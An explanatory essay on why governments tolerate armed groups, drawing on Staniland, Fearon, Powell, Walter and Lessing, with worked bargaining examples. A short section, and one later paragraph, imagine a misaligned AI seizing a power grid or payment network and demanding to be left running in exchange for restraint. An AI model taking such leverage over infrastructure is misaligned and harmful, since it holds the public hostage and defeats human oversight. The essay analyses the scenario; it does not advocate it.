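# When states tolerate armed groups they cannot defeat, and whether a hostile AI could be tolerated the same way

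## What it means for a state to tolerate an armed group

A government accommodates an armed group when it lets the group continue to exist in return for restraint. An armed group is an organised body outside the state's chain of command that could use force against the government, such as a rebel army, a militia, a cartel or a street gang. Restraint can mean fewer killings, no attacks on officials, or a promise to stay inside a certain area. Some governments write these arrangements down and renew them for decades, while others never admit to them.

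Tolerating an armed group fits badly with the usual definition of a state. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the human community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate physical violence within a given territory". An armed burglar does not break that monopoly, because nobody treats his force as lawful and the police will arrest him if they can. A tolerated armed group is harder to reconcile with the definition, because officials know that it exists, often know who leads it, and leave it alone. In *Militias, Ideology, and the State*, the political scientist Paul Staniland (2015) sets Weber's definition beside a passage from George Orwell in which a colonial official in Burma explains that he has started a rebellion but has no intention of joining it. Staniland argues that Weber's definition describes some places at some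 times, while many others are more like Orwell's Burma.

Exceptions to the monopoly are common. *States, Insurgents, and Wartime Political Orders* (Staniland 2012) describes bargains, deals and tacit understandings between states and insurgents as a common feature of civil wars. In the Indian state of Manipur alone, 25 armed groups had official agreements with the government to suspend operations in 2015, according to *Parallel Governance and Political Order in Contested Territory* (Thakur and Venugopal 2017). They occur in rich countries too. Even well-developed states have functional gaps in their governance, according to *Local Orders in an Age of International Disorder* (Brookings 2017), and *When Governments and Rebels Collude* (Staniland 2013) cites Chicago in the first half of the twentieth century as a case of ties between ruling parties, criminals and armed groups.

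Ukhrul, a hill district of Manipur with about 184,000 people, shows what toleration can look like locally. The National Socialist Council of Nagaland (Isak-Muivah), a Naga separatist group, has had a ceasefire with India since 1997. Thakur and Venugopal, who did fieldwork in the district between 2015 and 2017, found the group's regional office in the middle of Ukhrul town, a few kilometres from the Indian administration's offices. The group had a prison cell in its office and collected taxes to feed its fighters. Thakur and Venugopal concluded that it had more influence and legitimacy in the district than the Indian institutions did.

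### What the group wants

The value of an armed group's restraint to a government depends on the group's goal. A group that wants to take over the central government can offer little more than a pause in the fighting, since it can succeed only by removing that government. In Côte d'Ivoire, the Forces Nouvelles, a rebel coalition, seized the north in 2002 while trying to overthrow President Laurent Gbagbo. The rebels then worked with his ministries for years, but captured Abidjan, the economic capital, in the fighting that followed the 2010 election. The quiet years benefited the people who lived through them, but also gave both sides time to prepare for more fighting.

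Separatists want a region and don't need to take the capital, so a state can give them part of what they want by granting autonomy or local office. But the terms also affect other people. Thakur and Venugopal describe the Naga movement as an "umbrella" for the many ethnic insurgencies of India's north-east, so a concession to the Nagas becomes a precedent for the rest. The Naga organisation also claims hill country in Manipur that other communities regard as theirs. More than a hundred rounds of talks between 1997 and 2007 did not settle the matter.

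A cartel or gang that protects an illegal trade needs officials who look away, and it would gain little from governing in their place. It can therefore limit its violence without giving up much, at least where killing is bad for business. In return for fewer deaths, the government lets the trade go on, and much of the resulting harm falls on the people whom the group extorts.

Some groups serve a foreign patron. Salehyan (2010), in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, argues that states sponsor rebels abroad to avoid the burdens of confronting a rival directly, and lose some control over their own foreign policy as a result. The target government can therefore rely less on any promise of restraint, because the group may want to hold back when its patron does not, or may ignore its patron's order to do so.

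Exchange also seems impossible with some groups. The political scientist Fazal writes of "religionist rebels", who often have unlimited war aims and refuse to negotiate with the states whose sovereignty they challenge. A government may still use force to keep such a group's violence below some level, but it has little to offer in return for restraint. Groups can also move from one category to another. Militias become insurgents, insurgents turn to crime or run for office, and Staniland warns in his 2015 article against treating a group's political role as permanent.

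### Three meanings of "cannot defeat"

Saying that a state cannot defeat an armed group may mean that the state lacks the force, that victory would require too great a sacrifice, or that part of the state protects the group. The difference matters because each of these conditions ends differently.

The Democratic Republic of Congo is a clear example of a state that tolerates armed groups because it lacks the force to destroy them. Reno (2017) describes a country with minimal central control over large parts of its territory, poor roads and electricity, and difficult terrain. A determined president in Kinshasa could order the destruction of an armed group in the east and have nobody able to carry out the order. This kind of toleration lasts until the state acquires an effective army or outsiders lend it one.

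Perhaps more often, the government has the means to defeat the group but judges that the losses would be too great. These include soldiers, money, civilian lives and whatever damage the group would do while being defeated. Staniland writes in the 2015 article that governments in this position "price in" a certain amount of violence as part of governing. They often avoid killing a group's leaders for fear of setting off something worse. He names India, Nigeria and the Philippines as countries where state power can be substantial, but only when politicians have a motive to use it. A state's lack of control over an area is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the force to take control. India has one of the largest armies in the world, yet a scholar whom Thakur and Venugopal quote concluded that the state had no de facto sovereign control in major parts of the north-east.

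Protection from inside the state is the hardest of the three to see. Staniland's 2013 essay discusses reports that Indian politicians were colluding with Maoist insurgents, who wanted money and safety from repression and could supply votes and protection in return. In Karachi, the mainstream parties had armed wings of their own. This sort of toleration ends when the two sides' dependence on each other changes. In 1997, the provincial government of Pakistani Punjab turned on its armed Sunni sectarian allies after a landslide election victory meant it no longer depended on them. Staniland's account of the episode does not suggest that the police had suddenly become stronger.

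The three conditions can look alike from outside, and a government that shelters a group has every reason to claim it is too weak to defeat it. Staniland's work, as introduced in an interview with him in The Diplomat, starts from the puzzle that some governments crush tiny militant groups while tolerating much more powerful ones. This pattern is a reason not to take claims of weakness at face value. If military capacity alone decided which groups governments fought, weak groups would survive because they were too small to bother with, and governments would concentrate on the strong groups their armies could defeat.

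### Staniland's six orders and his later scale of four

Staniland's 2012 article sorts relations between states and insurgents into six orders, based on territorial control and cooperation. Either each side holds its own zone, or both operate across the same ground. Cooperation may be active, with the two sides coordinating what they do; passive, with each leaving the other alone within limits; or absent.

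| Order | Territory | Cooperation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sovereignty | Separate zones | Active | Northern Côte d'Ivoire from 2003, where the education ministry and the rebels organised national exams together |
| Spheres of influence | Separate zones | Passive | Pakistan's former tribal areas, where tribal councils governed outside national law |
| Clashing monopolies | Separate zones | None | The last years of Sri Lanka's war with the Tamil Tigers, which ended in 2009 |
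| Collusion | Same ground | Active | Indian politicians and Maoists who traded protection and votes |
| Tacit coexistence | Same ground | Passive | Bihar in the 1980s and 1990s, where security forces acted mainly to prevent major outbreaks of militia violence |
| Guerrilla disorder | Same ground | None | Kashmir at the height of its insurgency |

Staniland illustrated the scheme with cases from South Asia, some of which fit their row only loosely. The leaders of Pakistan's tribal areas, for example, were clients of the state more than rebels against it. Ukhrul is also hard to classify. Thakur and Venugopal describe "shared de facto sovereignty" there, but they also report that no ceasefire line separates the two forces and that neither exclusively controls any area, apart from a small radius around designated camps. On Staniland's axes, that puts Ukhrul among the orders where both sides share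 the same ground.

Staniland's later work classifies cases by the relationship between the government and the armed group, and no longer by territory. His *Armed Politics and the Study of Intrastate Conflict* (2017) used three categories, alliance, limited cooperation and military hostilities, and recorded whether each ended in collapse or in incorporation into the state. The *Introduction* (2021) to his book *Ordering Violence* describes four types of armed order, which it defines as the political relationship between a government and an armed group at a given moment. In total war, the government tries to destroy the group. Under containment, it uses force only when the group's violence exceeds the level it is willing to tolerate. Limited cooperation is a live-and-let-live bargain in which both sides hold back. In an alliance, they work together, usually against somebody else.

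Accommodation is in the middle of this scale. An ally is more than tolerated, because the government wants it to exist. Containment belongs in the middle if the group understands and keeps to the limit placed on it. Otherwise, containment is a low-intensity war. A group doesn't need to hold territory to have a place on the scale, so a gang can be compared with a rebel army.

A single government can use the whole range at once. India has fought the insurgents of Kashmir almost continuously, but *Counterinsurgents’ use of force and “armed orders” in Naga Northeast India* points out that in the north-east it has allowed arrangements that officials would think impossible in Kashmir. Staniland's explanation is that governments respond more to what a group stands for than to its strength. A government can also change how it treats a single group. Before 2009, Pakistan tried ceasefires with the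 factions that became the Pakistani Taliban, and in 2013 it sought an understanding again. From 2014 it carried out a fairly intense crackdown that contained the group without eliminating it, and in November 2021 it announced another ceasefire.

The book's reviewer in *E-International Relations* thinks even this is too simple. The reviewer suggests that total war and limited cooperation with Boko Haram may be happening at the same time in north-eastern Nigeria, depending on the locality and on which officers or politicians are involved. This is a serious objection to any study of toleration, because the people who make a deal on the state's behalf may not be the ones who break it.

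### The forms that accommodation takes

The least visible form of toleration is a tacit pact, which both sides observe without signing or admitting it. Each side learns the limits from what the other punishes. Much of the appeal is that the government can deny the pact, but there are no written terms to settle disagreements about the limits.

A truce is an open arrangement that someone has announced or signed. Its terms may specify roads and exact distances for troop withdrawals, or may be only a vague statement of good intentions. The Naga ceasefire began as a one-year measure, and the parties renewed it annually until 2007, when they extended it indefinitely. It covers only the military side of the conflict, so the contest for authority continued by other means, with the two governments in Ukhrul competing as administrators.

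A state may also cede territory, either by withdrawing its forces or by declining to extend its law. Pakistan declined to extend its law to its tribal areas, where it exerted influence mainly through appointed Political Agents. States that cede territory often also pay the armed group for restraint, which risks financing the group's next demand. Under British rule, favoured tribal leaders on the same frontier spent official money on weapons and used them to threaten British control further, according to a policy memo from the research network PONARS Eurasia.

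Absorption puts the group on the state's payroll or into its forces. In the Philippines, politicians have moved their private armies into official auxiliary units, where the men draw government pay and often go on serving the same patron. Staniland's 2015 article classes incorporation with suppression, because both aim to end the group as an independent actor. That fits cases where the state breaks up the old chain of command, but if the commander keeps his men, absorption is closer to toleration, even though the state pays them.

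Finally, a government can recognise a group's right to stay armed, as successive Lebanese governments did with Hezbollah. The group's weapons are then officially permitted rather than just overlooked, which makes it much harder for a later government to object to them.

### The comparison with AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Suppose one gained control of a power grid or a payment network, could wreck it faster than engineers could take it back, and demanded only to be left running. This would give the system leverage, meaning what one side can withhold from the other or inflict on it if there is no agreement. People would have to choose between fighting at once and losing the infrastructure, or leaving the system in place in return for restraint. Governments have faced roughly similar choices with armed groups, and some of the resulting arrangements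 have lasted for decades. Whether that record is a useful guide depends partly on the system's aim. A smuggling gang that wants officials to look away makes a similar demand, but a group that planned to take over the state would also ask to be left alone while it was still weak.

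## Bargaining models of war and coexistence

Political scientists often treat war as a failure of bargaining, in which two sides fight because they could not agree on how to divide something they both want. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) set out the main version of this theory for wars between states. Their reasoning also applies to governments and armed groups, because no court or police force can enforce a deal between them. *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) uses Fearon's article as one of two starting points for a model of civil war.

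### Why some deal should beat fighting

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so if both knew how a war would end, they would do better to agree on that result in advance. Fearon shows that they can still do better by agreeing when nobody knows who will win. He imagines two players dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

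In the general version, the stakes are worth 1, side A wins a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides c(A) and c(B). A would rather accept any share above p − c(A) than fight, and B would rather let A have any share below p + c(B) than fight. The distance between those limits, called the bargaining range, is c(A) + c(B). An armed group's strength therefore changes how much it can demand, but does not by itself rule out a deal.

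Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. Both sides must accept that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither side can enjoy gambling for its own sake. They must also be able to divide the stakes finely enough. Fearon thinks the last condition rarely fails, since rivals can pay each other money, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery. Powell goes further, arguing that indivisible stakes never explain a war on their own. The two sides could always hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the losses from fighting. If they don't, it is because the loser would not accept the result.

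This leaves two explanations for why rational opponents fight: they hide information from each other, or they cannot trust each other's promises.

### Private information

A government rarely knows exactly how many fighters a group has or how much punishment the group would take before giving in. A smaller offer lets the government keep more if the group accepts, but makes the group more likely to fight, so the government's best offer usually carries some risk of war.

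Asking the group's leaders would not help, because a weak group has an incentive to say it is strong. Fearon proves that in his model, announcements made at no loss to the speaker do not change the other side's demands or the risk of war. To be believed, a signal must be one that a weaker or less determined opponent would be unwilling to send, such as mobilising troops, and such signals can themselves lead to war. In 1904 Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians would not have believed claims about the quality of its army, and revealing its plan of attack would have spoiled the plan.

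Reputation gives both sides a further reason to fight. Fearon suggests that a small group may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue, and gives the Chechens as an example. A government with several armed groups on its territory has a similar motive to refuse a deal with one of them if the others would take the deal as a sign of weakness.

Private information is a less convincing explanation of long wars. Powell cites figures showing that of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. By then each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. A government that has lived beside an armed group for a decade has much the same knowledge, so the second explanation matters more for toleration.

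### The commitment problem

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fail to reach a deal that would benefit both, because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon's main example is preventive war, in which a declining side attacks a rising one while it still has the advantage. The declining side fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack.

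The rising side would like to prevent this by promising moderation, but nobody can hold it to the promise. It can offer compensation immediately, but only up to the value of what there is to divide then. Powell shows that when power shifts far and fast enough, that compensation plus any believable promise about the future is worth less to the declining side than fighting.

### A worked example

Suppose a state and an armed group are dividing the revenue of a region. The example makes these assumptions:

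- The revenue is worth 100 now and 300 later, and the two sides can divide it in any proportion.
- A war now decides who gets the whole 400, while a war later decides only the remaining 300. The winner takes everything and never has to fight again.
- The state would win a war now with probability 0.6.
- War costs the state 25 and the group 15, whenever it happens.
- Both sides know all these figures, value later revenue as much as present revenue, and care only about average results.
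- Either side can attack in either period.
- Nobody can enforce a promise about the later split, and neither side can borrow against later revenue.
- In the later period, the group proposes the split, and the state accepts anything at least as good as war.

War now is worth 0.6 × 400 − 25 = 215 to the state and 0.4 × 400 − 15 = 145 to the group. The total is 360, which is 40 less than the 400 they could divide in peace. Any split that gives the state between 215 and 255 is better for both sides than war.

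Suppose that toleration gives the group time to recruit, so that the state's chance of winning later falls to 0.3. A later war would then be worth only 0.3 × 300 − 25 = 65 to the state, and the group would have no reason to offer more. Even if the group gave up the entire 100 now, the state would end up with only 165. It can expect 215 from fighting at once, so it attacks. Both sides would have been better off with a split that gave the state 235 and the group 165, but the group could not commit to honoring it.

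If the state's chance of winning stayed at 0.6, a later war would be worth 155 to it. The state could then get up to 100 now and 155 later, so coexistence would be possible. If the group keeps growing but war costs the state 200 instead of 25, fighting now is worth only 40 to the state, so it does better by taking the 100 and tolerating the group.

The group benefits from the assumption that it proposes the later split. If the state proposed it instead, the state would only have to offer the group the 195 it could expect from a later war, and could keep 105.

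| Case | State's value for war now | Most it can get by tolerating, if the group proposes the later split | The same, if the state proposes it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength does not shift | 215 | 255 | 255 | Coexistence possible |
| State's later chance falls to 0.3 | 215 | 165 | 205 | State attacks |
| Same fall, but war costs the state 200 | 40 | 100 | 205 | State tolerates the group |

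Under Powell's general test, war follows if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than peace saves. Here, what the group could secure by fighting rises by 50, from 145 to 195, while peace saves only 40, so war follows. When war costs the state 200, peace saves 215, and the same gain is too small to cause a war.

A state may tolerate a group on very poor terms when war is expensive. If war would cost the state 200, it would lose more by fighting later than by giving up all the remaining revenue, so the group could take the full 300. An AI that held a power grid hostage would similarly make fighting more damaging, and it could demand more later if it grew stronger while people left it running.

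Small changes to the assumptions can also rule out coexistence between sides whose strength is stable. Powell points out that most models count the losses from war but not the expense of guarding against it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. In the example, if the two sides had to spend more than 40 between them on guarding against each other, at least one would do better by attacking. An advantage from striking first can also rule out coexistence. If a side's chance of winning were more than 10 percentage points higher when it attacked than when it was attacked, every split would give at least one side reason to launch a surprise attack. Surprise attack is a particular risk where soldiers and rebels live in the same towns.

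Concessions can shift power too. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns believed Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. But Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two sides bargain over territory that affects their strength and never fight, as long as each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. Fighting breaks out when one concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. A government could therefore lose most of a region to a tolerated group, a little at a time, without ever preferring war to the next concession.

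### Disarmament and the group's fear of betrayal

The state's promises are no more reliable than the group's. Walter (1997) argues in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that civil wars rarely end in negotiated settlements because a settlement normally requires the rebels to disarm. After a war between countries, each side keeps its army and can defend itself if the other cheats. Rebels who hand in their weapons can neither enforce the agreement nor survive an attack, so they may keep fighting even after both sides have settled their political differences.

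The worked example shows why. Suppose disarming raises the state's later chance of winning to 0.95. A later war would then be worth nothing to the group (0.05 × 300 − 15 = 0), so a state that proposed the later split could keep all the revenue. Even if the state gave the group all 100 now, the group would get less than the 145 it can expect from fighting. If the group could propose the later split, it would still end up with only 140.

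Walter tested her argument on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. All six in which an outside power guaranteed the rivals' security ended in a settlement that, by her coding, lasted at least five years. Without a guarantee, only two of 35 did. Outside powers might have offered guarantees where peace was already likely, so Walter also examined separately the 17 wars in which the sides had held serious negotiations. All six with a guarantee ended in a lasting settlement, compared with two of the eleven without one. These numbers are small, and some of the coding is generous. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, although historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990.

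The details of the cases support Walter's explanation more strongly than the totals do. The two wars settled without a guarantee were in Colombia and Yemen, where the rivals had no organised armies of their own to disband. Sudan's 1972 agreement had the weakest guarantee of the six, but it divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. Walter also found that demands to disarm made each side more afraid of attack, and that both sides were more willing to carry out a treaty when each could keep weapons that the other could see.

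Walter writes that rivals in a civil war can postpone disarmament but never avoid it. A tolerated group does avoid it, and can use its weapons to punish the state for breaking the deal. But the group can also use them to break the deal itself, and it may grow if it also keeps its recruits and taxes. The state also gives up whatever it could have gained by disarming the group. Zhukov (2016), using declassified records from the Soviet North Caucasus, found that forcible disarmament significantly reduced rebel violence in both the short and long term.

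Coexistence therefore depends on the balance of strength not shifting too far either way. In the worked example, if the state proposes the later split, a deal is possible only when the state's later chance of winning is between about 0.33 and 0.8. Below that range the state attacks before the group can grow, and above it the group fights before it becomes helpless. Limits on recruitment or heavy weapons could keep the balance within the range, if each side could verify that the other was complying. Conditional repression, in which the state hits violent groups harder, could also discourage the group from using its strength.

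Keeping its weapons does not guarantee that a group will get a deal. Only one of the seven separatist wars in Walter's data ended in a settlement, although she notes that her theory should make partition attractive because both sides would keep their armies. She suggests that governments fear looking weak to other challengers. In a later model, from Powell (2013), *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power*, a government leaves an opposition group armed only when it lacks the means to weaken the group. Otherwise, it always tries to end the group's existence as an armed force, buying it off if a monopoly of violence would bring only small economic gains and fighting if the gains would be large.

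### What the models can and cannot show

Bargaining models can show which conditions make toleration possible and how changing one affects the outcome if the others stay the same. A state is more willing to tolerate a group when war would do the state more harm, and less willing when the group is growing faster. An outsider who can punish cheating helps both sides.

The models cannot show how often these conditions hold. Nobody can measure a government's chance of winning a war it has not fought, and the figures in the worked example are only illustrations. Fearon accepts that rivals always have secrets and lack an enforcer, so these two facts alone cannot explain why one dispute leads to war and another does not. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up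 heads.

Another weakness of bargaining models is that they treat each side as a single decision-maker. Powell describes a government faction that starts a war because victory would improve its chances of staying in power, even though the country would be better off avoiding the war. A party that expects to win votes by crushing a gang could attack even if toleration would be better for the country. Leaders who profit from a group's protection could tolerate it even if fighting it would be better for the public.

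The theory also explains the start of a war better than its end. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that it does not explain how fighting could solve a commitment problem without destroying one side. If a state attacks because it cannot trust a growing group, a few months of inconclusive fighting give it no obvious reason to start trusting the group. Yet governments sometimes go back to tolerating a group they have fought. Pakistan, for example, announced a ceasefire with the Pakistani Taliban in 2021, after an earlier crackdown that had not destroyed them.

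## Models of repression that depends on the group's conduct

Drug cartels don't fit most bargaining models, which assume that whoever wins a war takes what the two sides were fighting over. A cartel that overthrew its government could hardly legalise its own trade, since other countries would treat the result as an outlaw state. A government that destroys a cartel cannot keep the drug profits, and it usually leaves the customers to a competitor. Yet cartels in Colombia, Mexico and Brazil have fought the state for years. The political scientist Benjamin Lessing has a theory of why they fight, and of how a government can induce them to stop while leaving them in business. The government can use conditional repression, which means hitting a group harder when it is violent than when it is not.

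### What cartels gain by fighting the state

In most places, drug traffickers stay anonymous, pay bribes and run from the police. Fighting back attracts more repression, and traffickers can't expect the victories that rebels sometimes win. By one count cited in *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* (Lessing 2014), rebels won outright in 24% of civil wars over the central government and 17% of those over autonomy. Lessing argues that cartels fight to change what officials do, and that they do this in two ways.

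In violent lobbying, a cartel pressures political leaders to change the law. Pablo Escobar, head of Colombia's Medellín cartel, used bombings, assassinations and kidnappings to fight the extradition of traffickers. He surrendered in 1991, after a new constitution banned extradition. In violent corruption, a cartel threatens the police officers, soldiers and judges who enforce the law, usually to make them accept a smaller bribe. Escobar did this too, with his offer of "plata o plomo" (silver or lead). His rivals in the Cali cartel preferred bribery, and one of their leaders said they bought judges instead of killing them.

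Violent lobbying is rarer because it needs a law that leaders might change. It also needs cooperation, since every trafficker benefits from a better law whether or not he contributed to the campaign. Escobar had both in the 1980s, when the legal status of extradition was unsettled and the Colombian cartels were at peace. *Bribes and Bullets* (Lessing 2016) finds that in Mexico and Brazil, terror tactics such as bombing and arson generated about a third as many news reports as attacks on enforcers, while in Colombia the two were about equal.

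### Why a crackdown can make violence pay

Lessing models violent corruption as a negotiation between a cartel and a corrupt police officer. The cartel first decides how many weapons to buy, then learns how much money it has made, which the officer cannot see. The officer demands a bribe, and the cartel can pay, hide or fight. If it doesn't pay, the officer enforces the law and the cartel loses part of its profit. Negotiations sometimes fail because the officer has to guess what the cartel can afford.

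The cartel will pay no more in bribes than it would lose to enforcement. When the government orders tougher enforcement, that potential loss grows, so a corrupt officer can charge more for not carrying out the order. The bribes can be large. The boss of Rio de Janeiro's biggest favela, or slum, reported regularly paying half his revenue in bribes, and an arrested trafficker in the Mexican state of Veracruz put his payments at about 75%.

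Weapons lower the bribe an officer demands from a cartel. In the ordinary case, the officer's best demand is (λ + hY)/2 if the cartel hides and (λ + fY − π)/2 if it fights. Here λ is the punishment the officer expects for taking a bribe, Y is the most the cartel could have earned, and π is the harm the officer expects to suffer in a fight. The share of profit the cartel would lose to enforcement is h if it hides and f if it fights, and f is smaller than h if the cartel has enough guns.

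In one of Lessing's simulations, enforcement is weak and the officer demands a bribe of 4.7 from a hiding cartel, which pays only 20% of the time, or 0.94 on average. Weapons would cut the demand to 1.9, but the average payment is too small to make them worth buying. After a crackdown, the hiding cartel would face a demand of 7 and pay it 44% of the time, or about 3.1 on average. The cartel then does better by arming, and it fights 30% of the time. Once a cartel is armed, further crackdowns bring more fighting if officers fear the cartel more than they fear punishment for corruption, which is likely in a police force where bribery is common and courts rarely punish it.

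A simpler example shows how conditional repression changes the choice. Suppose a cartel earns 100, and repression takes 40 of it whether the cartel hides or fights. Fighting costs another 10 but recovers 20 through intimidation. Hiding leaves the cartel with 60 and fighting leaves it with 100 − 40 − 10 + 20 = 70, so it fights. If repression instead takes 10 from a cartel that hides and 60 from one that fights, hiding leaves 90 and fighting leaves 100 − 60 − 10 + 20 = 50, so the cartel hides.

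The 20 from intimidation is unlikely to stay fixed, because intimidation is worth more when the losses it can avoid are larger. Suppose it recovers half of whatever repression takes. Unconditional repression of 10 then makes hiding worth 90 and fighting 85, but raising repression to 40 again makes fighting the better choice, so a crackdown would turn a peaceful cartel violent. Under the conditional policy, fighting would now be worth 60, still well below the 90 from hiding.

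The cartel in this example ends up 20 better off than when it fought. A government could avoid that by punishing violence more and changing nothing else, but Lessing points out that states usually hit violent cartels as hard as they can already. So in practice, conditional repression means going easier on cartels that don't attack the state. Police officers who take bribes then collect less, because they have less to threaten a quiet trafficker with. In Lessing's model, no policy minimizes corruption, drug profits and violence at once.

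A cartel may also be quiet because officials are too frightened to demand much of it, so it never has to carry out its threats. Lessing calls this coerced peace and counts Colombia in the early 1980s as a case, when officials were too afraid of Escobar to prosecute him. Mexico's long peace with its traffickers under one-party rule looked similar from outside, but there the state was the stronger side and took large, regular bribes. Counting attacks on the police would not distinguish the two cases, although only the Mexican traffickers held back because the government was strong.

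A cartel must also believe that restraint will earn it a reprieve. Lessing notes that a cartel that has already killed police officers may not get one. If the state would pursue it at full force regardless, a conditional policy can discourage other cartels from turning violent but gives this one no reason to stop. This is another commitment problem, and it is harder to solve than the one rebels face because governments can rarely even negotiate with traffickers in public.

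### Colombia, Mexico and Brazil

Lessing tested the theory by comparing the three countries, using interviews, official statistics and a dataset of more than 35,000 reports of cartel-related violence that he built with organisations in Bogotá, Rio de Janeiro and Mexico City. The sharpest contrast is between Mexico and Rio, which both sent large forces against traffickers, Mexico from 2006 and Rio from 2008. According to the 2014 paper, violence between cartels and the state rose ninefold in Mexico (tenfold in the 2016 version) and fell by about two-thirds in Rio.

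The two figures measure slightly different things. *Violent Corruption and Violent Lobbying* (Lessing 2012) lists Shirk and Ríos (2011) and Aranda (2011) as the sources for Mexico. For Rio, it uses state security records of civilians killed by police in armed confrontations, along with Lessing's own coding of news reports. An order to the police to shoot less would reduce the Rio figure even if traffickers changed nothing. The size of the fall also depends on the starting year. Police killings peaked at 1,330 in 2007 but averaged about 1,000 a year between 2002 and 2008. Measured against that average, the 525 killings in 2011 are a fall of a little under half.

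Mexico had practised conditional repression for decades. Under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, which governed until 2000, the Federal Security Directorate, a political police force, taxed traffickers and punished those who broke its rules. When the authorities arrested the country's leading trafficker, Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, in 1989, he neither resisted nor retaliated. The directorate had closed in 1985 after corruption scandals, and in the 1990s the party began losing local and state elections. Different parties then controlled different police forces, and no one could promise a cartel that good behaviour would protect it from all of them.

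President Felipe Calderón, who took office in December 2006, deliberately gave up conditionality. He promised "no truce and no quarter" and insisted the state was attacking every cartel without distinction. Toward the end of his term, several sources reported that the government had begun to single out the Zetas, the most brazen of the cartels, which it denied. By 2012 the Zetas had stopped threatening the state in their public banners and started playing down their hostility to it. One captured leader testified that he had told his men in Veracruz to lie low during a federal operation. This is useful evidence for Lessing's argument because the same cartel changed its conduct while much else in the country stayed the same. But the Zetas had also just lost several leaders, and may have changed simply because they were weaker.

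Breaking up large cartels does not always reduce violence. After Escobar's death in 1993, the smaller groups that replaced his cartel in Colombia mostly avoided attacking the state. Mexican officials took this as a reason to break up their own cartels, but the fragments were as violent as the originals. Lessing attributes the difference to Colombia's centralised security forces, which could punish the successor groups that used violence and leave the others alone.

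Other causes could have contributed in Mexico. Cartels that armed themselves to fight each other already had the guns to fight the police, and the cocaine trade had grown in the 1990s. Lessing accepts that any generalisation about such a complicated conflict is suspect. He also concedes in *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017) that the central variables, the prevalence of corruption and the extent of successful extortion, are difficult or impossible to observe.

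### Pacification in Rio de Janeiro

For decades before 2008, Rio's police raided favelas largely regardless of whether the traffickers there had been violent. Ignácio Cano, whose work Lessing cites, examined every police shooting of an alleged armed opponent over 30 months. He argued that police acting in genuine self-defence should wound more people than they kill, as they do in American cities. In Rio's favelas, police killed more than eight non-white people for each one they wounded. Traffickers who expected the police to shoot them anyway had little reason not to shoot first.

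In a small experiment in 2001, special police units in a handful of favelas left traffickers alone if they did not carry guns openly, sell drugs near schools or employ children. Homicides there fell to zero in the first year. In 2003 a hard-liner replaced the commander and resumed raids, and the traffickers began fighting again. The rules about schools and children had nothing to do with attacks on the state, which fits Lessing's view, reported by InSight Crime, that states can also make repression conditional on other criminal behaviour.

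The city-wide programme, Pacification, began in 2008. The state government announced each occupation in advance, which gave traffickers time to flee or put away their guns. Permanent community police units then moved in, with orders to put preventing violence ahead of seizing drugs. In November 2010, 2,700 police and soldiers entered Alemão, the main stronghold of Rio's largest cartel, where up to 1,000 armed men had gathered. The state's security secretary, José Beltrame, had told American officials to expect "traumatic violence", but the operation lasted a few hours and three people died. A year later the state took Rocinha, the largest favela, without firing a shot. Residents of pacified areas told researchers that the drugs and the traffickers were still there, but the guns had gone.

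Lessing thinks the change came too quickly to fit an alternative explanation, which is that the new police, young recruits trained in human rights, won over the residents and left the traffickers without support. Many traffickers stopped fighting while shock troops still occupied their neighbourhoods, and after decades of police brutality residents were slow to trust anyone in uniform.

The gains did not last. From 2013 traffickers in some of the larger pacified favelas resumed fighting, and this change was also abrupt. Lessing attributes it to the state having occupied more favelas than it could train and supply police for, which probably made the policy less conditional in practice. Official counts of police killings in Rio state later passed their 2007 peak, reaching more than 1,800 in 2019. In October 2025 a police raid on Alemão and neighbouring Penha left more than 120 people dead.

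A later evaluation by Magaloni, Franco-Vivanco and Melo (2020) found that Pacification also reduced fighting between gangs, but only in areas that several gangs were contesting. Its benefits therefore depended on local conditions as well as on the number of police. The reversal fits Lessing's theory, because gangs have little reason to fear a threat to return in force when the police have no officers left to send. It also shows that the programme had done little to change the gangs themselves, which had kept their trade and organisation and could rearm when the police became overstretched.

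### Why governments rarely keep repression conditional

In his dissertation, *The Logic of Violence in Criminal War*, Lessing identifies two main obstacles to making repression depend on a group's conduct. One is fragmentation of the security forces. A trafficker who keeps the peace with the city police gains little if the army raids him anyway. Calderón's government divided its list of cartel leaders among the army, the navy and the federal police, which then competed for prestigious arrests. Agencies often acted on intelligence immediately, fearing that it would leak or that another agency would use it first. None of them had much reason to wait and see how each cartel behaved.

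The other obstacle is leaders' public promises. A president who has vowed to eradicate the drug trade cannot easily explain why the police are ignoring a drug dealer. Colombia's government negotiated the demobilisation of the M-19 guerrillas but could not negotiate openly with Escobar, and Lessing believes the lack of open talks prolonged the bloodshed. Foreign pressure makes leniency harder still, since the United States can impose economic and diplomatic penalties on countries it judges uncooperative on drugs.

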